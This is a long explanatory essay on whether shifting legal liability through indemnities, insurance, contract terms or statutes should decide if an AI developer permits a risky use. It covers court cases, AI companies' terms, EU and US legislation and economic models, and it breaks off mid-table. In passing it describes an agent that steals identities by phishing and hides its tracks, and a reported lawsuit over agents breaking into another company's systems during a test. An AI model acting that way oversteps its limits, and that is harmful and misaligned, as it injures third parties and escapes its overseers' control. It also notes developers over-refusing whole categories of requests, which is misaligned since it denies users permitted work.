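# Why transferring legal liability does not settle whether an AI developer should permit a use

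## What does it mean to transfer liability for an AI use?

Liability is a legal duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm. Businesses often bargain over it. A cleaning contractor promises to cover a landlord's legal bills, a factory buys insurance, and a software company writes into its terms that it isn't liable to its users. The same bargaining now happens over artificial intelligence. A company that builds an AI model (the developer) sets the terms on which others may use it, and forbids some uses because they look too dangerous. A firm, agency or person that wants one of those uses (the customer) can offer to pay if anything goes wrong, provided the developer allows it. An insurer or a government can make a similar offer.

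An offer to take on the developer's liability removes one reason for refusing a use, since a developer that expects not to pay has less to fear from a lawsuit. It is harder to say whether the offer should settle the permission decision, which is the developer's choice to allow, restrict or refuse the use. That depends on what actually changes when the parties "transfer" liability, which is probably easiest to see by following one claim from the injury to the payment.

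### From injury to payment

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. McGee dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. If the product had been an AI agent, Tesla would be the developer and McGee the customer. Benavides and Angulo would be third parties, people harmed by a use who signed no contract with either.

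The victims' side had claims against both McGee and Tesla. McGee admitted fault and settled. Tesla fought the claims and, according to Fortune (2025), turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It awarded $42.6 million against Tesla in compensatory damages, which repay a loss, and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish and deter. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, backed the appeal, arguing that a company with the smaller share of the blame had done nothing to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

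Tesla's main defense was that McGee alone was to blame. That defense works much better against a customer than against a bystander. As Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out, most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and in most states a driver with two thirds of the fault collects nothing.

If McGee had signed an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses from legal claims, the trial would have run the same way, with the same plaintiffs and evidence. Tesla could have sought the $242.6 million from McGee only afterwards, and a private motorist might not have been able to pay it.

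New York courts describe indemnification as a right to "shift the entire loss to another", and it does this when the party making the promise has money or insurance. Risk Management Magazine's *Indemnity Contracts vs. Tort Law* (2013) describes a malpractice claim over emergency-room treatment in which the patient's side sued everyone involved, including the hospital. Under the indemnity, the physician's assistant, the supervising physician and their practice group paid the entire settlement, including the share the hospital would otherwise have owed.

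A party that agrees to cover the cost of a lawsuit tends to gain some control over it. Colorado Lawyer (2020) explains that a party that has promised to defend the other against claims normally gets to choose the lawyers and run the defense, though it may need the other side's consent to settle. So if a developer accepts such a promise from a customer, the customer's lawyers may be the ones arguing in court about how the developer built its model.

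### What the injured person has to prove

An invented example will help here. A water utility wants an AI agent, a system that acts on its own and does not merely answer questions, to operate the valves in its network. It offers to indemnify the developer against any claims. A disaster would cost $20 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. (Nobody running a real network would know these numbers so exactly.)

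If a resident injured in the disaster sues the developer, the default claim is negligence, and the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, stress that a company owes this duty of care, regardless of any contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, which includes people who drink the water.

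Legal scholars disagree about how far negligence law covers the decision to permit a use. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to take a narrow view. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. By analogy, a court would check whether the developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have let an AI run the valves at all. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful and thinks negligence is flexible enough to cover carelessly handing over a dangerous model, even one with no defect. If Weil is right, a developer could win in court even though its decision to permit the use was a bad one.

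Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the textbook examples of flying rubble from a neighbor's dynamite and a neighbor's pet tiger. Courts reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities and, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, rarely add to the list. Weil favors a version of it for AI because of cases like one in which a user tells an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent steals identities by phishing and hides its tracks. The user was not careless, and to win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to identify a precaution that it skipped and that would have prevented the theft, which they may be unable to do.

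Product liability applies to sellers of defective goods, and it is strict for some defects and closer to negligence for others. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, as if the utility had received a corrupted copy of the agent, and liability for it is strict. With a design defect, the design itself makes every copy dangerous, as with an agent that trusts a single sensor. Most US courts now weigh the risks of such a design against its usefulness, which brings the test close to negligence, as the policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger, for instance that the agent misreads frozen gauges.

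It is unsettled in the United States whether any of this covers AI models. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. In California, defendants cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law is clearer in the European Union, where *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026.

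### Five ways to shift the cost

People use "transferring liability" for at least five different arrangements, which differ mostly in whom they bind. The table assumes the developer is the party seeking protection.

| Arrangement | What it does | Whom it binds | Can a third party still sue the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indemnity | The customer promises to cover the developer's losses from claims | Customer and developer | Yes |
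| Disclaimer | The customer gives up claims of its own against the developer | Customer and developer | Yes |
| Cap on damages | The customer can claim only up to a fixed sum | Customer and developer | Yes, for the full loss |
| Liability insurance | An insurer covers claims for a premium, up to a limit and with exclusions | Insurer and policyholder | Yes |
| Liability shield | A law bars or limits claims against a class of defendants | Everyone subject to that law | No, or only as far as the law allows |

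Ball describes how software developers commonly offer their products as-is and disclaim all liability in long contracts that users cannot negotiate; courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods decades ago. A contract can also cap liability. In one dispute, a barbecue sauce company and its manufacturer had agreed that neither would owe the other more than two years' gross revenue from the products, and had excluded lost profits altogether.

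Either the developer or the customer can indemnify the other. Ball notes that cloud companies routinely indemnify their customers for low-risk uses. Here the utility is the customer, and it offers to indemnify the developer.

Only a liability shield can bind people who agreed to nothing, and only a legislature can create one. Ball's American examples include shields for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and websites that host other people's posts. Electrek reported that a Florida bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers, which drew on arguments much like those in Tesla's appeal, nearly got a hearing but died in committee in March 2026. The sponsor can file it again.

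### Why the victim can still sue

A private indemnity does not change the injured person's claim, because the injured person never signed it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), a restaurant worker had agreed to take any dispute with the employer to private arbitration. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued the employer in court anyway, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the suit because "a contract cannot bind a nonparty."

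The clearest statement on indemnities is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1985). A construction firm, Weber, had promised to indemnify a power company for injuries arising from Weber's work, even where the power company's own negligence was a cause. After a man named Austro was injured, a jury found the power company grossly negligent. Lower courts refused to enforce the promise, reasoning that nobody may contract out of gross negligence. The Court of Appeals reversed, distinguishing clauses that strip the injured person of a claim from indemnities, which "simply shift the source of compensation." Austro could recover in full either way, so Weber had to reimburse the power company.

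The promise has some value to a developer because, in New York, it can cover even very careless conduct. But the developer remains the defendant, a jury may see its internal documents, and the developer must still pay the judgment if the promisor doesn't.

The European directive makes the same separation in law. No contract may limit or exclude a maker's liability toward the injured person, and that liability is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. A firm that has paid can then seek to recover the money from the other liable firms. The directive expressly allows one kind of private transfer, in which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agrees not to recover the cost from that company, and this agreement does not affect the victim's claim.

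Ball has proposed going further. AI companies would sign contracts with their customers, some of which would include compensation for bystanders, and in exchange the companies would be shielded from tort claims. A reader of the essay replied that the hard case is a negligent developer and an injured stranger who have no contract with each other, and that the stranger's willingness to accept any terms depends on what the law would give them without a contract. That seems right. Without the shield, Ball's contracts would bind only the people who sign them.

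### What usually stays with the wrongdoer

Some consequences cannot be transferred even if both parties agree. For example, a customer can pay a developer's legal fees but cannot be convicted of a crime in its place.

It is less certain whether a company can insure against regulatory fines. Abraham (2023), in *The Insurability of Civil Fines and Penalties*, found that only a few jurisdictions had considered the question, and expects the answer to vary with the violation and with the state's attitude to punitive damages. According to Cooper & Scully's *Public Policy and Coverage for Exemplary Damages*, the legislature or highest court has addressed whether punitive damages are insurable in 45 states. Public policy generally permits the insurance in 25 of them and broadly prohibits it in eight. Cover is harder to get than these counts suggest, because the insurer Chubb finds that, on some data,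 nearly all punitive awards happen in states with restrictions or unsettled law. Whether someone else could pay punitive damages like Tesla's $200 million thus depends a good deal on the state where the case is tried.

Courts are strictest about deliberate wrongdoing. In the barbecue-sauce case, *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025), the sauce company alleged that its manufacturer had secretly offered to clone the sauce and sell it directly to the retailer. The manufacturer invoked the contract's limits on damages. The Supreme Court of California held that those limits could not apply to willful injury, because the legislature did not intend to let parties "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay" to inflict it. California also bars insurers from covering willful torts and refuses to enforce releases for gross negligence. That refusal is consistent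 with New York's rule in the Austro case, because a release takes away the victim's claim and an indemnity does not.

Legislatures sometimes restrict indemnities too. A New Mexico ruling published on NMOneSource, the state's legal database, depends on a statute covering agreements about mines and about wells for oil, gas or water. The statute limits promises in those agreements to indemnify for death, injury or property damage. A utility that draws from wells might want to check the statute before offering an indemnity.

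### Three questions in one offer

The utility's offer treats three questions as one: whether the use may go ahead, who pays if it goes wrong, and who is entitled to decide. The indemnity covers only payment, and only in part, because it divides costs between the utility and the developer but residents can still sue either of them. It also depends on the utility being able to pay $20 billion.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has remarked that nobody can deploy powerful AI until some human is indemnifying it, and Ball quotes him with approval. This is a plausible forecast of what courts and the public will demand, but it makes indemnity a necessary condition for deployment, not a sufficient one. When the utility signs, the yearly chance of disaster is still 1 in 1,000. Installing the safeguard would reduce it to 1 in 2,000, but the indemnity does not oblige anyone to install it.

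Who decides is also a separate question. The utility knows its valves, the developer knows its model, and a regulator may have powers over both, but the residents carry most of the physical risk. Weil observes that people in the residents' position have no market leverage over a developer because they are not its customers. A financial agreement between the utility and the developer does not give either of them the residents' consent.

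## What do AI contracts and laws now shift, and onto whom?

Unlike the invented water utility, most customers don't bargain over liability and accept the developer's terms. In those terms, the developer usually makes business customers one substantial promise, about copyright, and leaves them with most of the other risks. Legislatures can change what injured third parties may claim, and some now want to widen those claims while others want to narrow them.

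### Copyright indemnities

A business that publishes a model's output can be sued for infringing the copyright of a book or photograph it has never seen, because only the developer knows what the model trained on. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers of its Copilot assistants against such suits, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*. By the end of that year Adobe, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Shutterstock and Anthropic were offering similar protection. People using free versions were generally not covered, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

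Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use, contain a fairly typical indemnity. If someone sues a customer claiming that its paid use of Claude, or something Claude produced, violates intellectual property rights, Anthropic defends the suit and pays any judgment. The indemnity also covers claims about the data Anthropic used in training. Anthropic controls the defense, as indemnifiers usually do, and the customer can reject a settlement only if the settlement would require the customer to admit wrongdoing or liability, or to take on a continuing obligation.

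Anthropic's protection for customers has many exceptions. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim comes from the customer's own prompts and data, or from changes the customer made to the output. Customers can also lose cover by combining the output with another company's technology. Anthropic does not cover customers who should have known they were infringing someone's rights, patent claims over building an invention described in an output, or trademark claims over using an output commercially.

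OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, updated November 13) make a similar promise to businesses that build on its models and to organizations on its Enterprise plans. Unlike Anthropic's indemnity clause, they withdraw the protection if a customer disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. The utility's offer to its developer, by contrast, did not depend on any precaution.

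OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta products or for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. A synthetic voice that resembles a living actor's is an obvious source of lawsuits. Developers seem willing to cover the risks they can roughly predict, and they leave customers with the rest.

Many smaller companies offer less. An unsigned compilation at stateofai.pages.dev cites March 2025 figures from TermScout, a contract analysis company, and Stanford's CodeX center, according to which 33% of AI vendors indemnify customers for intellectual property claims, while 88% cap their own liability. The compilation gets Anthropic's cap for business customers wrong, so its figures deserve some caution, but the gap between the two percentages is large.

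### What the indemnities leave out

None of these promises covers a physical injury, a loss caused by bad advice, or damage done by an agent. Anthropic's business terms require customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare organizations, but its terms require users to verify the information and not to rely mainly on it in decisions about a patient. Users of OpenAI's financial service also remain responsible for the decisions they make with it.

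A business customer can recover very little for its own losses. Anthropic provides its services "as is", limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and rules out claims for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent. If the utility paid $2 million a year for its agent, it could recover at most $2 million after a $20 billion disaster, or 0.01% of the loss. But California law governs the contract for most customers outside Europe, and under the barbecue-sauce ruling, Anthropic could not use the cap to avoid paying for a willful injury.

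Under the same terms, a bystander's claim may stay with whichever company is sued. The customer must indemnify Anthropic against a third-party claim if the claim relates to data the customer supplied or if the customer broke Anthropic's rules on use. Suppose Anthropic had expressly allowed the utility to let Claude operate its valves, and a resident then sued Anthropic over a flood. The utility would have broken no rule, so Anthropic could demand reimbursement only by arguing that the claim related to the utility's data, such as its sensor readings. If the resident sued the utility instead, Anthropic would owe it nothing, because the claim does not concern intellectual property.

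So a developer that permits a dangerous use may lose an indemnity it would have had if the customer had gone ahead without permission. This helps explain the utility's special offer, which would restore that protection. The possible loss of indemnity also gives a developer a purely financial reason to formally forbid a use while tolerating it in practice, which is a poor way to run a safety policy.

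The table compares Anthropic's business terms with its consumer terms.

| What goes wrong | Business customer | Consumer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copyright owner sues over an output | Anthropic covers the customer, with no cap | The user covers Anthropic |
| A wrong answer costs the customer or user money | Claims stop at 12 months' fees | Claims stop at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
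| A permitted use injures a stranger | Neither covers the other, unless the claim relates to the customer's data | The user covers Anthropic |
| A forbidden use injures a stranger | The customer covers Anthropic | The user covers Anthropic |

The table shows only who reimburses whom, not whom a stranger can sue.

### Consumers and their agents

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) place nearly all the risk on the user. Users agree to cover Anthropic's losses, with no upper limit, from any claim related to their use of the service, including actions Claude takes on their behalf. Anthropic disclaims liability to the user as far as the law allows and caps whatever remains at the larger of six months' payments and $100, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

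The user's promise probably gives Anthropic almost no protection against a serious claim, because very few Claude subscribers could pay a judgment like the one against Tesla. The promise may matter more when the user is a small company with some assets, or when the claim is modest.

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can act and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf, for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences, and for every transaction. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user has to take it up with the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates these provisions to September 30, 2026.

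A shop that receives a mistaken order from an OpenAI agent has not accepted OpenAI's terms, and neither has a company whose files an agent deletes. Whether they can recover their losses from OpenAI or the user depends on law that courts have hardly begun to apply.

Ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Its agents can keep deep access to a customer's systems and work for days largely on their own. Anthropic listed several unsettled legal questions, including whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when an agent can commit its user to a deal.

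Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gave an early view in September. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should answer for a result nobody foresaw. OpenAI's terms make the user responsible in that case, though only as between the user and OpenAI.

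### Indemnities and insurance in Anthropic's filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic made public its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover.

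The uncapped indemnities match the business terms, which limit liability to 12 months' fees but exempt each side's promise to indemnify. A customer that pays $10,000 a year could in principle leave Anthropic to pay a judgment of many millions. Many claims could also arrive at once, because thousands of customers use the same models, and a ruling against one model's training data might support lawsuits against all of those customers. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that the application of copyright law to model training "has not been authoritatively resolved", as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* by ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), a newsletter on AI and copyright.

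The $1.5 billion settlement came from a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic itself over how it had obtained their books, not from an indemnity. Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Another federal judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books.

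No customer could easily have taken over this liability, because the conduct came before any customer's use and Anthropic's business terms do not require either side to indemnify the other for the other's own violations of law. Insurance covered only part of it. Anthropic, which reported first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, could bear the rest, and its stock market listing made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). A startup with the same history might well have gone bankrupt. A severe AI incident would be harder to pay for, and Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

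According to the registration statement, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A customer's indemnity protects the shareholders but does little for the other people whose interests Anthropic must weigh when deciding whether to permit a use.

### Europe makes software a product

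The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, a person injured by an AI system will have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

Proving a defect in an AI model is hard for an outsider, and the directive makes it easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes an element of the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume that element once the claimant shows it is likely. A developer whose model forms part of another company's product can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Developers also remain responsible for defects caused by later updates they control, or by their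 failure to supply a needed safety update.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), loss of personal data, and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would probably not help people who lost only money in the earlier example of an agent that stole identities to raise money for a business. It also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A maker can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defense. Developers will presumably use this defense often, because they cannot fully predict how their models behave.

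A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have filled some of these gaps by helping people who sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The directive could have helped companies as well as individuals, and covered claims such as discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

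Opponents of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive had argued that the product liability rules and the AI Act were already enough, and that a third set of rules would burden companies. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected to its withdrawal. Supporters feared that victims would face 27 different national systems of negligence law. I think Voss's side had the better case on coverage, although nobody knows how many more claims victims could have won under the directive.

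### American bills in both directions

As introduced, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect the developer of a highly capable model from liability for "critical harms" if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in events such as an attack with a biological weapon.

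OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it concentrates on the most serious risks while keeping the technology available, and that it would help states avoid conflicting rules. Supporters can also argue that a developer has little control over a determined criminal who misuses its model. Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that a transparency law should not free companies from accountability.

The Illinois bill would excuse negligence that leads to a critical harm. A developer that skipped a reasonable precaution, without being reckless, could still be sued over one death but not over a critical harm that killed 100 people. A published report shows what the company intends to do, but it is a weak substitute for a court's judgment about whether the company did enough. The bill is still a proposal and will lapse when the current legislature ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

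Two bills in Congress take opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people and government lawyers sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive those rights or unreasonably limit liability, so clauses like the ones described above might become unenforceable. Supporters argue that AI companies should be liable for dangerous products, as carmakers are. Critics usually object that a general-purpose model has far more uses than a car, so its developer cannot foresee them all, and that fear of lawsuits would keep useful systems off the market.

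Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over their models' errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the models to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documentation about its model's design and limits, and the immunity would not cover cases such as recklessness or fraud. The professional would remain responsible. Lummis argues that professionals who understand a tool's limits are well placed to decide when to trust it, and that immunity would give developers a reason to publish those limits.

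The RISE Act resembles what OpenAI already does by contract when it tells healthcare customers to verify ChatGPT's output, except that the law would bind the patient. Today, a patient harmed because a doctor followed a chatbot's bad advice can try to sue both the doctor and the developer. Under the bill, the patient could sue only the doctor in most cases. That might be acceptable if the doctor could have caught the mistake, but it is harder to defend if only the developer could have.

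Neither federal bill has become law, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A government plaintiff

Governments can also sue, even if they were not injured and have not signed anything. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into the systems of another AI company during a security test. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

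OpenAI's terms of service cannot limit this suit, for the same reason that the restaurant worker's arbitration agreement could not stop the federal agency in the Waffle House case. An indemnity could at most pay OpenAI back afterwards, and here OpenAI would have trouble finding anyone to ask, because the agents were taking a test rather than working for a customer.

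## When is transferring liability a good enough answer?

An indemnity does not require anyone to install a safeguard, but economists who study accidents reasonably argue that a payer with $20 billion at stake will want one anyway. On this view, a developer can let whoever has agreed to pay decide whether to permit the use.

### Bargaining over the safeguard

The economist Ronald Coase made the underlying argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). His best-known example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's crops. Suppose the cattle do $1,000 of damage a year and a fence costs $100. If the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, the rancher builds the fence. If it doesn't, the farmer pays for the fence, because it costs less than the lost crops. The law affects only who pays for the fence, not whether it gets built. This depends on bargaining being cheap, and Coase knew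 that it often isn't.

Suppose for now that the water utility could pay $20 billion and that its engineers can check whether the safeguard is running. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $20 million a year, and the safeguard halves it. If the developer bears the loss, it will spend $5 million on the safeguard to save $10 million. If the utility has taken over the loss, it will offer the developer up to $10 million for the safeguard, and the developer should accept anything over $5 million. Someone pays for the safeguard either way, so the indemnity doesn't increase the expected loss.

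The same arithmetic can settle whether the utility should use the agent at all. With the safeguard, the agent costs $15 million a year in precautions and expected losses. A utility that bears this cost will use the agent if it saves $30 million a year, but not if it saves $12 million. The developer probably doesn't know how much the agent would save and could easily refuse a worthwhile use, which is the best argument for letting the payer decide.

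The residents take no part in the bargain. It works for them only because they can sue and make someone who does take part pay for their losses. If the utility does not have to pay for some of those losses, it will spend too little on preventing them.

### The Hand test

Courts have a similar calculation. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Economists usually count only the harm the precaution would prevent. The utility's safeguard costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of expected loss, so skipping it fails the Hand test.

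The Harvard economist Steven Shavell did much to turn this logic into a theory. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), he writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the resulting chance of an accident, and h for the harm. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is as low as possible. For the utility, that sum is $20 million without the safeguard and $15 million with it. Under strict liability, the payer faces exactly that sum. Under negligence, the payer avoids liability by taking the care that courts require, so it takes that much care if the courts set the standard correctly. Insurance does not change this result if the insurer can see how careful its policyholder is, because it would charge the utility about $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it.

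Under a negligence rule, however, the residents' claims fail once the developer has installed the safeguard, because nobody has been careless. The developer then owes nothing, so the indemnity covers nothing, and the residents bear the remaining $10 million a year of expected loss. The utility weighs the agent's benefits against a cost of $5 million instead of the full $15 million, so it would go ahead with a use worth only $8 million.

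Shavell argues more generally that negligence controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do, and that the error grows with the harm that remains after everyone has been careful. Weil makes much the same point about the SUV, complaining that courts look at the driving and ignore the choice to make the trip. The utility could fix this by promising to compensate residents whether or not anyone was careless, which goes well beyond an ordinary indemnity.

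### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Most people who get hurt in accidents never had the chance to bargain. For these cases, Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law place the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider". This is whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

With AI, the customer will sometimes have the better precaution. Suppose the utility could also halve the risk by paying an engineer $3 million a year to approve large valve movements, which is less than the developer's safeguard costs. With the engineer at work, adding the safeguard would prevent only another $5 million of expected loss, which is exactly what it costs. If a court would otherwise put the loss on the developer, an indemnity can correct that mistake by moving the loss to the utility.

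a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* makes a more practical version of this argument. It concedes that developers are better placed than users to change a model's design, but objects that the changes would often be too broad. A developer trying to bring the risk of misuse close to zero might refuse whole categories of request or make every answer more generic, which would make the tool much less useful for everyone else. The guide therefore proposes that courts presume users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault. a16z is a venture capital firm with a stake in keeping AI startups out of court, but its point about overly broad precautions is fair, since a customer can often restrict one use without affecting any other.

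Calabresi's test is harder to apply when both sides can take useful precautions. *Regulating Autonomous and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that users best understand their own use but may be unaware of failures that companies further up the supply chain have found, so no one has all the relevant information. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), when several parties could each reduce the harm, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to spend too little on precautions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests considering both each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to repair it. A customer may be well placed to prevent harm but lack the resources to repair it.

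### Models of developer and operator liability

Economists have recently started to model AI liability directly, and one of their results supports the utility's offer. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) imagine an expert, such as a doctor, who must choose between a safe option and a risky one that could injure a client. The expert can consult an AI that sometimes hallucinates, giving a confident answer without a sound basis. Checking the answer costs money and catches only some hallucinations. Before any of this, the developer decides how much to spend on making the AI more accurate.

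If the operator (here the expert, in the other example the utility) is liable, it checks the AI and takes risks exactly as often as is best for everyone, including the client, which economists call the "first-best" outcome. If the developer is liable, the expert has an extra reason to consult the AI, because someone else will pay if the advice is bad. The expert then often checks too little and takes too much risk, though a doctor worried about reputation can err in the opposite direction.

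Operator liability also leads the developer to spend the first-best amount on accuracy if the expert can see how accurate the AI is, because the developer can then charge more for a better one. If the expert can't see this, a developer that bears no liability gains nothing by improving its AI, and in the economic model it provides only the accuracy that was available for free.

In the paper's numerical example, the risky option is worth 4 to the expert. It goes wrong 30% of the time, which costs the client 20 and the expert 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The formulas imply that a liable expert would ignore an AI that avoids hallucinating less than about 14% of the time, check the favorable answers of one that does so between 14% and 89% of the time, and trust a more accurate one without checking. When accuracy is hidden, operator liability gives the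 better overall result if the AI starts out between about 14% and 65% accurate. Above 65%, developer liability does better, because checking adds less and the developer's spending matters more.

So as the technology improves, this argument for transferring liability to the customer weakens, at least while customers can't see how accurate the AI is. De Chiara and colleagues also find that when accuracy is hidden, developer liability is always better for low-risk activities, meaning those worth doing even without the AI's advice. For these activities, the expert behaves the same way whoever is liable, so liability can affect only the developer's spending.

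These results assume that the operator can always pay, that the injured client always collects, that the harm is financial and compensation fully covers it, and that everyone knows how likely the risky option is to go wrong. De Chiara and colleagues also treat all parties as risk neutral, meaning that they consider a certain loss of $20 million no better or worse than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20 billion, though few utilities would see it that way.

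Hay and Spier (2005), whose work De Chiara and colleagues build on, study manufacturers whose customers injure other people with their products. Making the customers solely liable gives the first-best outcome as long as they can pay for all the harm and can see how much the manufacturer has spent on safety. If customers can't pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. In the utility's case, the developer would stay liable for whatever part of the $20 billion the utility could not pay.

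Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more optimistic about a developer that bears no liability. In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to several competing firms, and only the firms lose money when the AI misbehaves. The developer still invests in safety because firms will pay higher fees for a model that causes them fewer accidents. Making the developer liable leads to a similar result, as Coase would have expected. The results of the two models differ mainly because Tsoy's firms know how much the developer has invested when they negotiate fees, while De Chiara and colleagues' expert can only guess.

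Even in Tsoy's model, the developer may invest too little, because it invests first and negotiates afterwards. Suppose the utility's developer had to build the $5 million safeguard before agreeing on a price, and expected to negotiate 40% of the safeguard's $10 million value. It would expect to receive only $4 million, so it wouldn't build the safeguard. A contract signed in advance would avoid this. Tsoy's model also covers only the smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

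Research on other products gives some support to emphasizing what buyers can see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews this research and reports that the less consumers can see of a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level. A firm's reputation can often make up for this, though less well in very competitive markets. The review also finds that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety in practice, so the exact predictions of any of these models deserve little weight.

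### Shavell's four grounds

A developer deciding whether to permit a use is in something like a regulator's position. It sets a rule before any harm has happened, whereas liability works by threatening to send a bill afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four grounds for choosing between these methods:

| Ground | Liability works better when | Rules set in advance work better when |
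| --- | --- | --- |
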